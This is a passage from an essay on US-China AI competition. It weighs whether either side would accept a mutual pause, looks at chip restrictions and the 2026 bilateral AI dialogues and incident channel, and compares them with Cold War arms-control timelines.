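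If China objects to slowing down as such, an agreement is a long way off. If it objects to slowing down while America keeps the better chips, its position is reasonable, because a pause on those terms would keep it in second place. If a mutual pause in the second table were worth only 1.5 to China, it would prefer the 2 it could get by racing alone, and would race whatever the United States did, however much it feared losing control. To change this, American negotiators might have to offer China more chips, under inspection. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while restricting its access to chips, but he may not be able to do both.

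Later in the month, Chinese and American officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled another dialogue for November. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered the steps important.

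Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report. This contrast hardly fits the common assumption that China would be the side to refuse to stop. Xi's remark commits him to very little, and a government can talk about human control while racing as fast as it can. But a president who doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to value winning the race at less than 4, so for now persuading Washington may be as hard as persuading Beijing.

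An incident channel lets officials warn each other that a runaway system isn't an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and agreed to stop most nuclear tests that August, but they didn't sign a treaty limiting their long-range missiles until 1972. If an agreement on AI also took nine years after its own hotline, it would come in 2035.
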